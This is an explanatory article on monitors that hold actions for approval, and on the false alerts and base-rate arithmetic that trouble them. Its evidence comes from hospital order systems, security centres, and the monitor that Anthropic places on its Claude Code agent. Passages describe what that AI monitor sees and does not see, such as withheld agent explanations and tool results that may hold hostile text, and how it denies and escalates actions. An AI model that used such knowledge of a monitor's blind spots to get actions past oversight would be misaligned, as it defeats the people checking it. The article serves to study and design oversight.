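# False alarms and alert fatigue in monitors that hold actions for approval

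## What it means for a monitor to hold an action

Many organisations run software that checks actions before they take effect. Hospital ordering systems compare prescriptions with the patient's age, allergies and kidney function, and banks screen payments for fraud. More recently, software companies have begun to check the commands of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands. A *monitor* is an automated system that examines actions and raises an *alert* when it judges one dangerous. Some monitors only raise alerts, while others also hold the action, which means it does not take effect until someone releases it.

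Holding an action is useful because a warning about a payment does little good once the money has gone. But unlike a simple alarm, a hold stops harmless work when the monitor is wrong, and somebody has to review that work before it can restart.

### What goes into a monitor and what comes out

A monitor works from a limited record of the situation. *Evaluation of the effect of refined management of prospective prescription review rules* (Pan, Lu and Yan, 2026) describes a prescription monitor at a county-level hospital in Yuyao, China. When a doctor saves a prescription, the ordering system sends the review system the diagnosis, drug, dose, route, patient details, laboratory results and earlier medication. The review system applies its rules and returns a result within five seconds. The hospital wrote 63 rules of its own for antibiotics, which flag prescriptions such as ceftriaxone more than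 once a day or moxifloxacin for a child.

Designers sometimes withhold information from a monitor on purpose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor for Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing software and running commands on a user's computer. The monitor is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of earlier commands, which may contain hostile text from a web page. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

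The monitor usually scores how suspicious an action is and raises an alert if the score reaches a *threshold*. A lower threshold catches more dangerous actions but also stops more harmless ones. Rule-based systems and some language models return only a yes or no, but their designers can still make them more or less strict. Anthropic's monitor makes a quick first pass with an instruction to err on the side of blocking, then reconsiders whatever it flagged with an instruction to reason carefully. The second pass clears most of the false alerts but also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first pass had flagged.

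Wherever the threshold is set, each action has four possible outcomes. The monitor may flag a dangerous action (a true alert) or fail to flag it (a miss). It may flag a harmless action (a false alert) or let it pass (a correct silence).

Take an invented firm whose AI agents perform 10,000 checked actions in an eight-hour day, 10 of them dangerous. The *base rate*, the share of all examined actions that really are dangerous, is therefore 0.1%. The firm's monitor flags 80% of the dangerous actions, which is its *detection rate*, and 2% of the harmless ones, which is its *false-positive rate*. A day at the firm then looks like this:

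| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 8 true alerts | 2 misses | 10 |
| **Harmless** | about 200 false alerts | about 9,790 correct silences | 9,990 |
| **Total** | about 208 | about 9,792 | 10,000 |

The 2% false-positive rate is a share of the harmless actions, though many readers take it for a share of the alerts. At this firm, about 200 of 208 alerts are false, or 96%. The monitor's *precision*, the share of its alerts that are correct, is therefore just under 4%. Precision depends on both the monitor and the base rate, and Bayes' theorem gives the exact relationship.

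Specialists mix up the two quantities as well. Meteorologists call them the false alarm rate (the share of non-events that drew a warning) and the false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that were wrong). *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier paper by the same researchers, who had written "rate" where they meant "ratio". They also surveyed American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 and found 26 articles that used the terms, 10 of them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. They advised stating how the figure is calculated, which is good advice for monitors too. Anthropic defines its false-positive rate as the fraction of benign actions that the monitor blocks, and reports 0.4% on its own employees' use of Claude Code. That figure alone is not enough to work out how many of the blocks were mistakes.

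### From a log entry to a refusal

Once a monitor flags an action, the system around it can respond more or less forcefully. In the table below, the operator is whoever takes the action, such as a doctor, a payments clerk, or an AI agent.

| Response | Who can release the action | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | No release needed | The action runs |
| Warn | The operator, by carrying on | The action runs, unless the warning needs a click |
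| Warn and require a reason | The operator, by giving one | The action waits |
| Block until a person approves | An approver other than the operator | Depends on the system: the action waits, lapses or runs |
| Refuse outright | Nobody; the operator must change the action | The action never runs |

An *advisory hold* warns the operator of the danger and may require a reason for proceeding, but the operator can go ahead without anyone else's approval. A *blocking hold* stops the flagged action from running until a person or system with authority releases it. The *approver* is the person who decides whether a held action may run, though some systems give that decision to a second automated check. Outright refusal is stricter than a blocking hold because nobody can approve the action.

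The hospital in Yuyao uses most of this range. According to Pan and colleagues, the lowest-level alert only adds an entry to the pharmacists' log, and the next level shows the doctor a pop-up. Above that, the system intercepts the prescription, and the doctor must write a justification for a pharmacist to review. For contraindicated drugs, the system blocks the prescription and the doctor cannot appeal.

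A difference in the last column of the table can turn one kind of hold into another. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai that has reminder, warning and mandatory levels. At the warning level, a doctor who disagrees with the alert must write down a reason. If a pharmacist is online, the reason goes to the pharmacist, who has 30 seconds to respond. If the pharmacist doesn't respond in that time, the system issues the prescription.

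At the warning level, the doctor can reject even a pharmacist's objection, document a reason and proceed. Pharmacists reviewed 1,384 of the 123,914 prescriptions that the system flagged in 2024, and 295 of those reviews, about one in five, ran out of time. Doctors rejected 60 of the pharmacists' objections, and 58 of those prescriptions went out. Because the doctor can nearly always proceed alone, the warning level is an advisory hold with some extra steps, although a flow chart would show it as a blocking hold with an approver.

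Claude Code has the opposite default. In its manual mode, the agent stops before most commands and asks the user to approve them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, when the program runs non-interactively, it denies any command that needs approval unless the user has arranged approval beforehand. In the automated mode, a reviewer program stands in for the user, and the action is denied if the reviewer fails to return a verdict, for example because the check timed out. The agent receives the reason for a denial and can look for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and turns to a human, or shuts the agent down if no human is available.

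Neither default is right everywhere. A prescription that waits for an absent pharmacist may leave a patient untreated, whereas a coding agent that waits overnight often loses only time. The harm from a delay also depends on which other actions are waiting for the held one. Suppose an agent has to back up a database before altering it. The alteration is a *dependent action*, one that cannot start until an earlier action, which may be held, has finished. A false alert on the backup therefore stops both.

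### Passive alerts, soft stops and hard stops

Much of the evidence on holds comes from hospitals, which have their own names for these responses, though the names are less settled than they seem. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* (Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 14 hospital administrators and 38 prescribers about a 2017 state law that limits a first opioid prescription to five days' supply for acute pain and seven days' after surgery. Many hospitals had built the limit into their electronic records. In the classification the paper uses, a prescriber can move past a *passive alert* without responding and can close a *soft stop* without making any decision, but must respond to a *hard stop* to continue.

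That definition of a hard stop covers two different things. One prescriber described a flag that required a click on yes or no to indicate whether the prescription complied with the law. Another said that the system would not accept an order outside the limits. The administrators were also inconsistent, often using "alerts" and "reminders" for changes that in practice worked as hard stops.

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, use a stricter definition, in which a hard stop either prevents the action altogether or allows it only if a third party overrides the stop. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, define it in nearly the same way. A soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgement, while a hard stop prevents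 the action or allows it only after a significant step, such as a call to a pharmacist or a specialist. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes one such scheme, in which doctors had to telephone the laboratory before they could repeat any of more than 1,200 tests.

Researchers also use "hard stop" loosely. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, a review, found two types of hard stop in its sample, an interruptive alert and a restrictive stop. A result about "hard stops" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who could release the order. If the doctor could do it alone with a click, the study tested an advisory hold. The telephone call to the laboratory makes a hold blocking, because a second person has to take part.

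### Why an override does not prove an alert false

An *override* is an operator's decision to proceed despite an alert. Overrides are easy to count, but a high override rate doesn't prove that most of a monitor's alerts are false, because operators may be wrong to override them.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, assessed separately whether an alert suited the patient and whether the doctor responded well to it. They studied the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul, where medication warnings appear as text beside the order and need no response. They drew 382 cases from 20 alerts selected as frequently overridden. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and made both judgments.

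Only 28 of the 382 alerts were appropriate. Doctors overrode 355 alerts and were right to do so in 340 cases, but the other 15 overrides were of appropriate alerts, more than half of the 28. Counting every override as a false alert would therefore have misclassified most of the appropriate ones. Compliance doesn't prove that an alert was appropriate either. In eight cases the doctor went along with an inappropriate alert, and the reviewers judged that response inappropriate too.

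The computer logs did not reliably show even what the doctors had done. In the logs, 182 of the 382 cases were not overrides, but the researchers read the records and found that in many of those cases the doctor had dropped the order and then placed the same one again within 48 hours.

Park and colleagues deliberately chose alerts that doctors often dismissed, so these figures do not give a typical override rate. The reviewers' judgements were also hard to make. Their agreement was 0.47 on the alerts and only 0.28 on the doctors' responses, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The distinction still holds, because it requires only that doctors sometimes dismissed sound warnings.

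People may dismiss a valid warning because of *alert fatigue*, a decline in attention or response to alerts that comes from exposure to many of them. For audible alarms from bedside monitors and other hospital devices, the usual term is "alarm fatigue". A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, since a fully attentive doctor would also override 340 bad alerts.

### Three positions

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about what a monitor should do with a suspicious action. Some would block it until another person has reviewed it, arguing that operators dismiss warnings. Feldman and colleagues conclude that well-designed hard stops have been more successful at changing unsafe plans. Others would warn the operator and let them decide, because the operator often has information about the case that the monitor lacks, and because a wrongful block can itself do harm. *The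 Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of trials and other studies, cites an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays in treatment, though it also cites a finding that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A third group would pass the action to a second automated check and involve a person only when that check cannot resolve it. Anthropic does this with its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* defends the approach partly by citing that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. The company reads this as a sign that manual review can become a habit, but grants that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

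## Why most alerts are false when the danger is rare

When dangerous actions are rare, most of the actions a monitor flags are harmless, even if the monitor makes few mistakes. This follows from simple arithmetic, and all three positions have to deal with it.

At the invented firm, only 8 of the day's 208 alerts are true, a precision of about 4%. The monitor wrongly flags only 2% of harmless actions, but there are 999 harmless actions for every dangerous one, so false alerts far outnumber true ones.

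Some improvements help much more than others:

| Change at the firm | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| Detection rate rises from 80% to 100% | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| False-positive rate falls from 2% to 0.4% | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| False-positive rate falls from 2% to 0.08% | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Base rate rises from 0.1% to 1% | 80 | 198 | 29% |

Detecting every dangerous action would add two true alerts but remove no false ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.4%, the rate Anthropic reports for its coding agent's monitor, would remove 160 false alerts, but five in six of the remaining alerts would still be false.

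Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result for any set of numbers. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of all actions, a share *bd* is dangerous and flagged, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* is harmless and flagged. Precision is the dangerous part of the flagged total:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

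The formula is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

At the firm, the odds that an action is dangerous are 1 to 999 before the monitor examines it. An alert multiplies those odds by *d*/*f*, which is 80% divided by 2%, or 40, bringing them to about 1 to 25. Better detection can raise the multiplier only to 50, because the detection rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing the false-positive rate can raise it further, though doing so usually lowers detection somewhat.

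An alert with a precision of 4% can still be useful. The chance that an action is dangerous is 1 in 1,000 before the alert and 1 in 26 after it, and a 1 in 26 chance of losing a database may well justify a check.

### Axelsson's argument

Computer security researchers ran into this problem with intrusion detection systems, programs that search records of computer activity for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) described a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, which produces a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million come from intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

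Suppose that the system detects all 20 of those records. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the remaining records produce about 10 false alerts, so 20 of the 30 alerts, or two thirds, are true. (The paper misprints 0.66 as "0.66%".) With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share is still 58%. But with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there are about 1,000 false alerts, and only 2% of all alerts are true even if the system detects all 20 records. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for such a system is its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise intrusions.

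The installation in Axelsson's example has one security officer, who probably has other duties. If every ten records are grouped into one event, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day, alongside at most two true ones. Axelsson believed that even an officer with time to investigate every alarm would soon learn to ignore them all because so few were real.

The arithmetic does not depend on that conjecture, which had little evidence behind it at the time. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), acknowledges that nobody had yet tested it experimentally in intrusion detection, and relies on research with operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. Researchers have since tested the conjecture on security alerts, for example in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection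 False Alarm Rate* (2023).

The journal version also compares the target of 1 in 100,000 with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times the target. A few came close to it, including the best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. But that evaluation used simulated traffic, and Axelsson doubted the result would carry over to a working network.

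### Why people expect alerts to be right

People tend to judge how likely something is from the evidence in front of them and overlook how common it is in general. Psychologists call this *base-rate neglect*, or the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. In a population of a million, 100 people are ill and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

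Stallings (2014), in *The Base Rate Fallacy*, describes a study in which the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini gave a similar problem to a group of people, many of them physicians. The test was 87% accurate, 1% of the population had the disease, and participants had to give the probability that someone who tested positive was healthy. The correct answer is about 94%, but most people said 13%, and the vast majority gave a figure below 50%. Stallings does not report how many people took part, so the account is better evidence of the kind of mistake people make than of how common it is.

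The popular answer of 13% is the test's false-positive rate. The participants confused the share of healthy people who test positive with the share of positive results that are wrong. Buyers of monitors can easily make the same mistake with a vendor's figures, by assuming that 98% of the alerts from a "98% accurate" product will be right. The invented firm's monitor is 98% accurate, and 96% of its alerts are false. Accuracy is a poor guide in any case, because a monitor that never raised an alert would be right about 99.9% of the firm's actions.

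Security teams' success stories show the same confusion. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) cites a team whose "true positive rate" rose from 7% to 33% after it changed how it handled alerts. Strictly, the true positive rate is the share of attacks detected, so a rate of 7% would mean the team was missing 93% of attacks before the change. The team probably meant that 7% of its alerts were true.

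People who answer alerts overreact when they neglect the base rate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that someone who ignores how few users are hackers will act on every signal, at great cost, but that ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes rules for waiting before acting on a signal.

The same arithmetic applies to careful reviewers, because they also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 security analysts six real cases from their own workplace, two of which were genuine threats. The analysts judged 60 of 72 correctly, or 83%. Counting skipped cases as errors, they recognised the genuine threats 19 times out of 24 and the false alarms 41 times out of 48. Reviewers with the same error rates would confirm about 6 of the invented firm's 8 true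 alerts, but also about 29 of its 200 false ones. Fewer than one in five of the actions they confirmed as dangerous would actually be dangerous. These rates come from only six cases per analyst, reviewed in half an hour, but any reviewer who sometimes mistakes a harmless action for a dangerous one will face the same problem.

### What analysts call a false positive

Axelsson's calculation assumes that every alert is plainly true or false. This distinction is less clear in *security operations centres*, the teams that review an organisation's security alerts. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres, mostly in the UK. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's figure, not a measurement. In the survey, one respondent said that 1 in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

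Most of the alerts the interviewees complained about were *benign triggers*, in which the monitor correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One interviewee's system kept flagging outdated versions of Java at companies that still used them. Other alerts were mistakes. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

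For a monitor that holds actions, a benign trigger is a false alert. If the monitor stops a legitimate backup because it looks like data theft, the backup is just as late as if the monitor had misread the command. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that benign triggers should not count as failures of the technology, which is reasonable when comparing detectors. The distinction is also useful for repairs, since the fix for a benign trigger is more information about the organisation, whereas the fix for the drop-table alarm is a better rule.

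Failed attacks raise the opposite problem. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, examined 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They sorted the alerts by cause:

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
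| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

About 1 alert in 13,000 was true if only successful attacks count, but at least 27% were true if failed attacks count as well. Security centres often use the narrow definition. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) studied a commercial centre that treats an alert as true only if it leads to an incident report, which normally requires at least one successful step in an attack. Over 390 days, the centre recorded about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents for two of its customers, although the alert count includes alerts from rules it had switched off as too noisy.

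A monitor that holds actions cannot use the narrow definition, because it must judge an action before anyone knows whether it would succeed. An attempt to steal a password is dangerous when the monitor examines it, even if the password turns out to be useless. The tiny percentages from security centres therefore understate how precise a comparable monitor would be. They also come from networks that outsiders constantly probe, and the mix of actions inside a hospital or a software firm may be very different.

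### Records, actions and sessions

Precision also depends on what counts as one item. Of the 1,114 alerts that Yang and colleagues linked to successful attacks, 1,101 came from a single incident, in which an intruder took over a database server and used it to scan other machines and guess their passwords. The other 13 came from two other attacks. Without that single incident, about one alert in a million would have come from a successful attack.

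The monitoring software had also merged many alerts, so a scan of 200 machines could appear as a single entry. When the researchers expanded these entries to one alert per machine, the total rose from 14.4 million to 49.5 million.

In the journal version, Axelsson concedes that treating ten records as one event avoids this question. A session with hundreds of actions is more likely than a single action to include something dangerous, but it is also more likely to include a false alert, so using a larger unit may help less than it seems to.

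Suppose that the invented firm's 10,000 actions fall into 100 sessions of 100 actions each, and that the 10 dangerous actions are in 10 different sessions. The base rate is now 10% of sessions instead of 0.1% of actions. If the monitor stops a session whenever it flags any action in it, and the false alerts are spread at random, it will stop nearly all of the 10 dangerous sessions and about 78 of the 90 harmless ones. Precision rises from 4% to 11%, but the monitor has not improved, and it stops about 88 of the 100 sessions. Judging whole sessions helps only if the monitor uses the extra context to distinguish dangerous sessions from harmless ones, for example by noticing that a suspicious command follows from the user's request.

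A firm should count whatever the hold stops. This means counting commands if a false alert delays one command, and sessions if it shuts down the agent.

### Raising the base rate by filtering

An organisation can also raise the base rate by checking fewer harmless actions. Suppose the firm exempts 9,000 harmless actions, such as reading public files, leaving 1,000 actions that include all 10 dangerous ones. The base rate rises tenfold, to 1%. If the monitor still flags 2% of the harmless actions it examines, it produces 20 false alerts instead of 200, and precision rises to 29%.

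That gain depends on where the false alerts came from. If the monitor rarely flagged the exempted actions, nearly all of the 200 false alerts remain, and the false-positive rate among the remaining actions is about 20%. The firm saves some computing time, but its reviewers have about as much to do as before. The best candidates for exemption are the harmless actions that set off the most alerts. There may be only a few kinds of these actions, since Teuwen and Zambon found that a minority of rules caused most of the alerts at their centre.

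A system can also filter alerts before a person sees them. Uetz and colleagues ranked alerts by simple signs of danger, such as whether several different rules had fired on the same machine within a short time. Across eight datasets, a true alert ranked above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when they ranked alerts by the severity level of the rule. Reviewers who start at the top of such a list will see a higher share of true alerts, but how much higher can't be calculated from the 92% alone, because that figure is the same whether true alerts are common or rare.

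The same caution applies to tests of AI systems that screen alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of using a language model to investigate alerts, and every one missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The paper's own design, in which separate AI agents challenge and judge a proposed verdict, missed 3%. About 95% of the alerts it passed to humans were real attacks.

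In the test, 18% of the alerts were attacks. The reported scores imply that the system wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If only 1 alert in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would produce about 120 false referrals for each true one, and precision would fall from 95% to below 1%. The test was also unusually easy in one respect, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have done better than the AI system. Nobody could have known in advance which rules to choose, but the pattern makes the 1.2% a doubtful guide to performance elsewhere.

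Filters can also let real attacks through. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular program or account. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. Among the exclusions based on a file's location or name, 64% would cover any program whose author picked the right file name. An attacker who knows about such an exclusion can avoid the alert without any special access. Each exclusion may have been sensible when it was added, but the gain in precision comes with some loss in the detection rate.

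## The case for holds that block

Supporters of blocking holds argue that a monitor's detection rate overstates the protection it gives, because operators dismiss most of the warnings they can dismiss, including some true ones. If operators at the invented firm overrode true alerts as often as the Seoul doctors overrode appropriate ones (15 times in 28), the dangerous action would go ahead after about four of the firm's eight true alerts. A monitor that detects 80% of dangerous actions would then prevent only about 37% of them.

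Blocking matters most when nobody can repair the damage. A firm can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall a payment that a thief has already withdrawn, and a hospital can't reverse a fatal bleed. Supporters argue that a mistaken block usually causes only a delay, which the approver can cut short, so they would accept many short delays to prevent one serious harm.

### How often clinicians override drug alerts

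Hospitals have the best records of dismissed warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The range was 46% to 95% for allergy alerts and 56.3% to 95.6% for drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode at least 82% of dose alerts in every study that reported them separately. Many of these overrides were justified, which is central to the case for advisory holds.

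Asking people why they override an alert may not change much. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined a year of allergy alerts at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Each alert halted the order until the doctor accepted the alert or chose a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 alerts, most often with the reason "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Some told the researchers informally that they expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

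The doctors overrode 98.5% of the alerts that listed a potentially life-threatening reaction, almost the same rate as for milder ones. A supporter of blocking would say that doctors who weighed each alert would have treated the two groups more differently, although listing a severe reaction doesn't make an alert more likely to be true, and 70% of the alerts concerned patients who had already received the same drug. These figures don't measure how many patients the overrides put at risk.

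### Two trials of stronger alerts

If the problem is that people dismiss alerts, a more demanding alert should help. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, led two randomised trials of that idea, which began a week apart in August 2006. Both involved warfarin, which slows blood clotting and can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with certain other drugs.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, studied alerts about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. Half of the clinicians in the trial saw the ordering system's standard alert, which needed no response, and the other half saw a custom alert that required one. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug that triggered the alert.

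The second trial tested something much closer to a blocking hold. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, studied orders combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which Strom considers one of the very few drug interactions of proven importance. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a pop-up told the clinician that the system could not process the order. The clinician could release it by entering one particular reason, the prevention of Pneumocystis pneumonia (a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems), or by phoning a pharmacist to bypass the system. In the control group, pharmacists phoned anyone who had ordered both drugs, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

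| | Warfarin with anti-inflammatory drugs | Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1,963 | 1,981 |
| Duration | 16 months | 6 months, stopped early |
| Alert on trial | Demanded a response from the clinician | Refused the order without one set reason or a call to a pharmacist |
| Control group | Passive alert | Calls from pharmacists |
| Desired responses, alert on trial | 114 of 464 (25%) | 111 of 194 (57.2%) |
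| Desired responses, control group | 154 of 560 (28%) | 20 of 148 (13.5%) |

Requiring a response had no measurable benefit. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the custom alert as with the passive one (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), a result consistent with either a modest benefit or a considerable harm. By contrast, the near hard stop made the desired response about four times as common.

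The two trials differed in their drugs and their control groups, so the gap between 25% and 57.2% does not come from a randomised comparison. The second trial also counted a response as desired only if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so a pharmacist's call that changed the order later would not have counted. This may have made the control group look worse than it was. Even so, only the alert that blocked the order did better than its control group, and by a wide margin.

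### The four delayed treatments

The best-known objection to blocking also comes from the second trial. The university's ethics board stopped it in February 2007 because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, none of the four was harmed. But Strom told HealthExec that the intervention "later caused harm", apparently meaning the delays.

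The board first rejected the trial because the new alert seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It later approved the trial on condition that the researchers watch for injuries and stop early if they found any. A hospital that installed the same alert without watching for injuries might never have noticed the delays.

Four delays among 194 alerts is about one in 50. The main result could not reveal these delays, because giving up on a drug that the patient needed would have counted as a desired response. It also measured orders rather than bleeding, so it can't show whether the block prevented more harm than it risked. The delays also weaken the argument from irreversible harm, because someone with a dangerous clot who goes without warfarin may suffer an injury as permanent as one caused by a bleed.

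The hospitals went back to relying on pharmacists. When a clinician orders both drugs, a pharmacist calls to work out whether the prescription should change. About 300 patients a year still receive the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

A supporter of blocking could blame how the alert released orders. The screen accepted only one reason, so a doctor with any other good reason had to stop work and make a call. A better hold might accept more reasons or send the order straight to a pharmacist. But each extra reason a doctor can enter alone makes the hold more like an alert that can be dismissed, and an order sent to a pharmacist still waits until the pharmacist reads it.

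### A laboratory stop that needs a phone call

Cleveland Clinic, a large Ohio hospital group, has run a stricter block since 2011 with much less trouble. The block stops doctors at the main campus from ordering a laboratory test the patient has already had that day.

The clinic began with a pop-up that doctors could dismiss. In *Strategies for Appropriate Test Utilization* (2014), Procop, who helped lead the project, recalls that specialists with a select group of patients tended to heed it. When all the clinic's doctors got the same kind of pop-up on a common test for the gut infection *C. difficile*, most ignored it. Procop told Physician's Weekly that doctors only rarely read the alert before closing it.

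The clinic then replaced the pop-up with a block. The screen shows the earlier result and does not accept the new order, and a doctor who still wants the test must phone the laboratory's service desk. The doctors insisted on having this option, according to *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (Today's Hospitalist, 2014).

The clinic introduced the block cautiously, starting with a dozen tests that the whole medical staff had a chance to vet. It received no complaints, so it extended the list to more than 1,200 tests but left off any that doctors disputed. A technician who knew the project could quickly take a test off the list if blocking it caused trouble.

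*Duplicate laboratory test reduction using a clinical decision support tool* (Procop, Yerian and colleagues, 2014) reported that the block stopped 11,790 duplicate orders in two years, with no reported ill effects. *Reducing duplicate testing* (Procop, Keating and colleagues, 2015) compared the block with a dismissible alert used at the clinic's regional hospitals. The block stopped 92.3% of duplicate orders, and the alert stopped 42.6%. The sites also differed in other ways, since about half the practitioners at the regional hospitals were in private practice and many of them gave their orders to a clerk.

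The gap between the block and the dismissible alert has since widened. Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship* reports that the block fired 14,952 times in 2024 and that doctors obtained a release 107 times, or 0.7%. The dismissible alert stopped only about 15% of duplicate tests that year, down from 40% in 2013. The mix of tests and hospitals may have changed, but supporters of blocking would predict a decline of that size. The dismissible alert still prevented more tests in total, 20,086 against 14,845, because it fired far more often.

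The block seems to work mostly because it is inconvenient. The service desk records who is calling and why, then gives the doctor a code that releases the order. Procop's own explanation is that many doctors will do without a duplicate if getting it takes a few extra steps. The 0.7% release rate therefore doesn't prove that the other 99.3% of the orders were unnecessary, because some may have come from doctors who needed the test but had no time to phone. The clinic can tolerate blocking some needed tests because the doctor already has a result from the same day.

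Some gentler designs also work. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* reports that unintentional duplicate laboratory orders fell by 49% at a Boston hospital after the hospital highlighted in red the tests that someone had already ordered. The highlight appeared before the doctor chose the test, whereas a pop-up usually appears afterwards. Dismissible alerts may therefore be weak partly because of their timing.

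### What the reviews found

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in 2018, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, both kinds improved on having no alert by about the same amount. None of the studies compared rates of adverse events, so these results do not show that hard stops made patients safer.

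The review also recorded several ways in which hard stops went wrong:

- Three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found that hard stops were unpopular, and people looked for ways round them.
- One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. Some avoided the template, and the hospital got no more documentation than before.
- In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the level that triggered the stop.
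- Doctors who faced a compulsory pain assessment often took the fastest route through it, even when this left an inaccurate or contradictory record.

Most of these failures involved stops that users could satisfy or avoid by themselves. If a required field accepts anything, a false entry releases the action as easily as a true one. Involving a second person makes such evasion harder but causes the kind of delay that ended the Philadelphia trial.

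A more recent comparison also favours hard stops, though its main measure is weak. *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 652-bed hospital in New York State that wanted fewer *C. difficile* tests on patients taking laxatives, which cause diarrhoea themselves. The hospital first used a soft stop, and for six months a doctor contacted everyone who ignored it, but the recorded infection rate did not change. The rate fell when a hard stop replaced the soft one. However, the hospital counts infections by positive tests, so testing fewer people lowers the rate even if just as many are ill.

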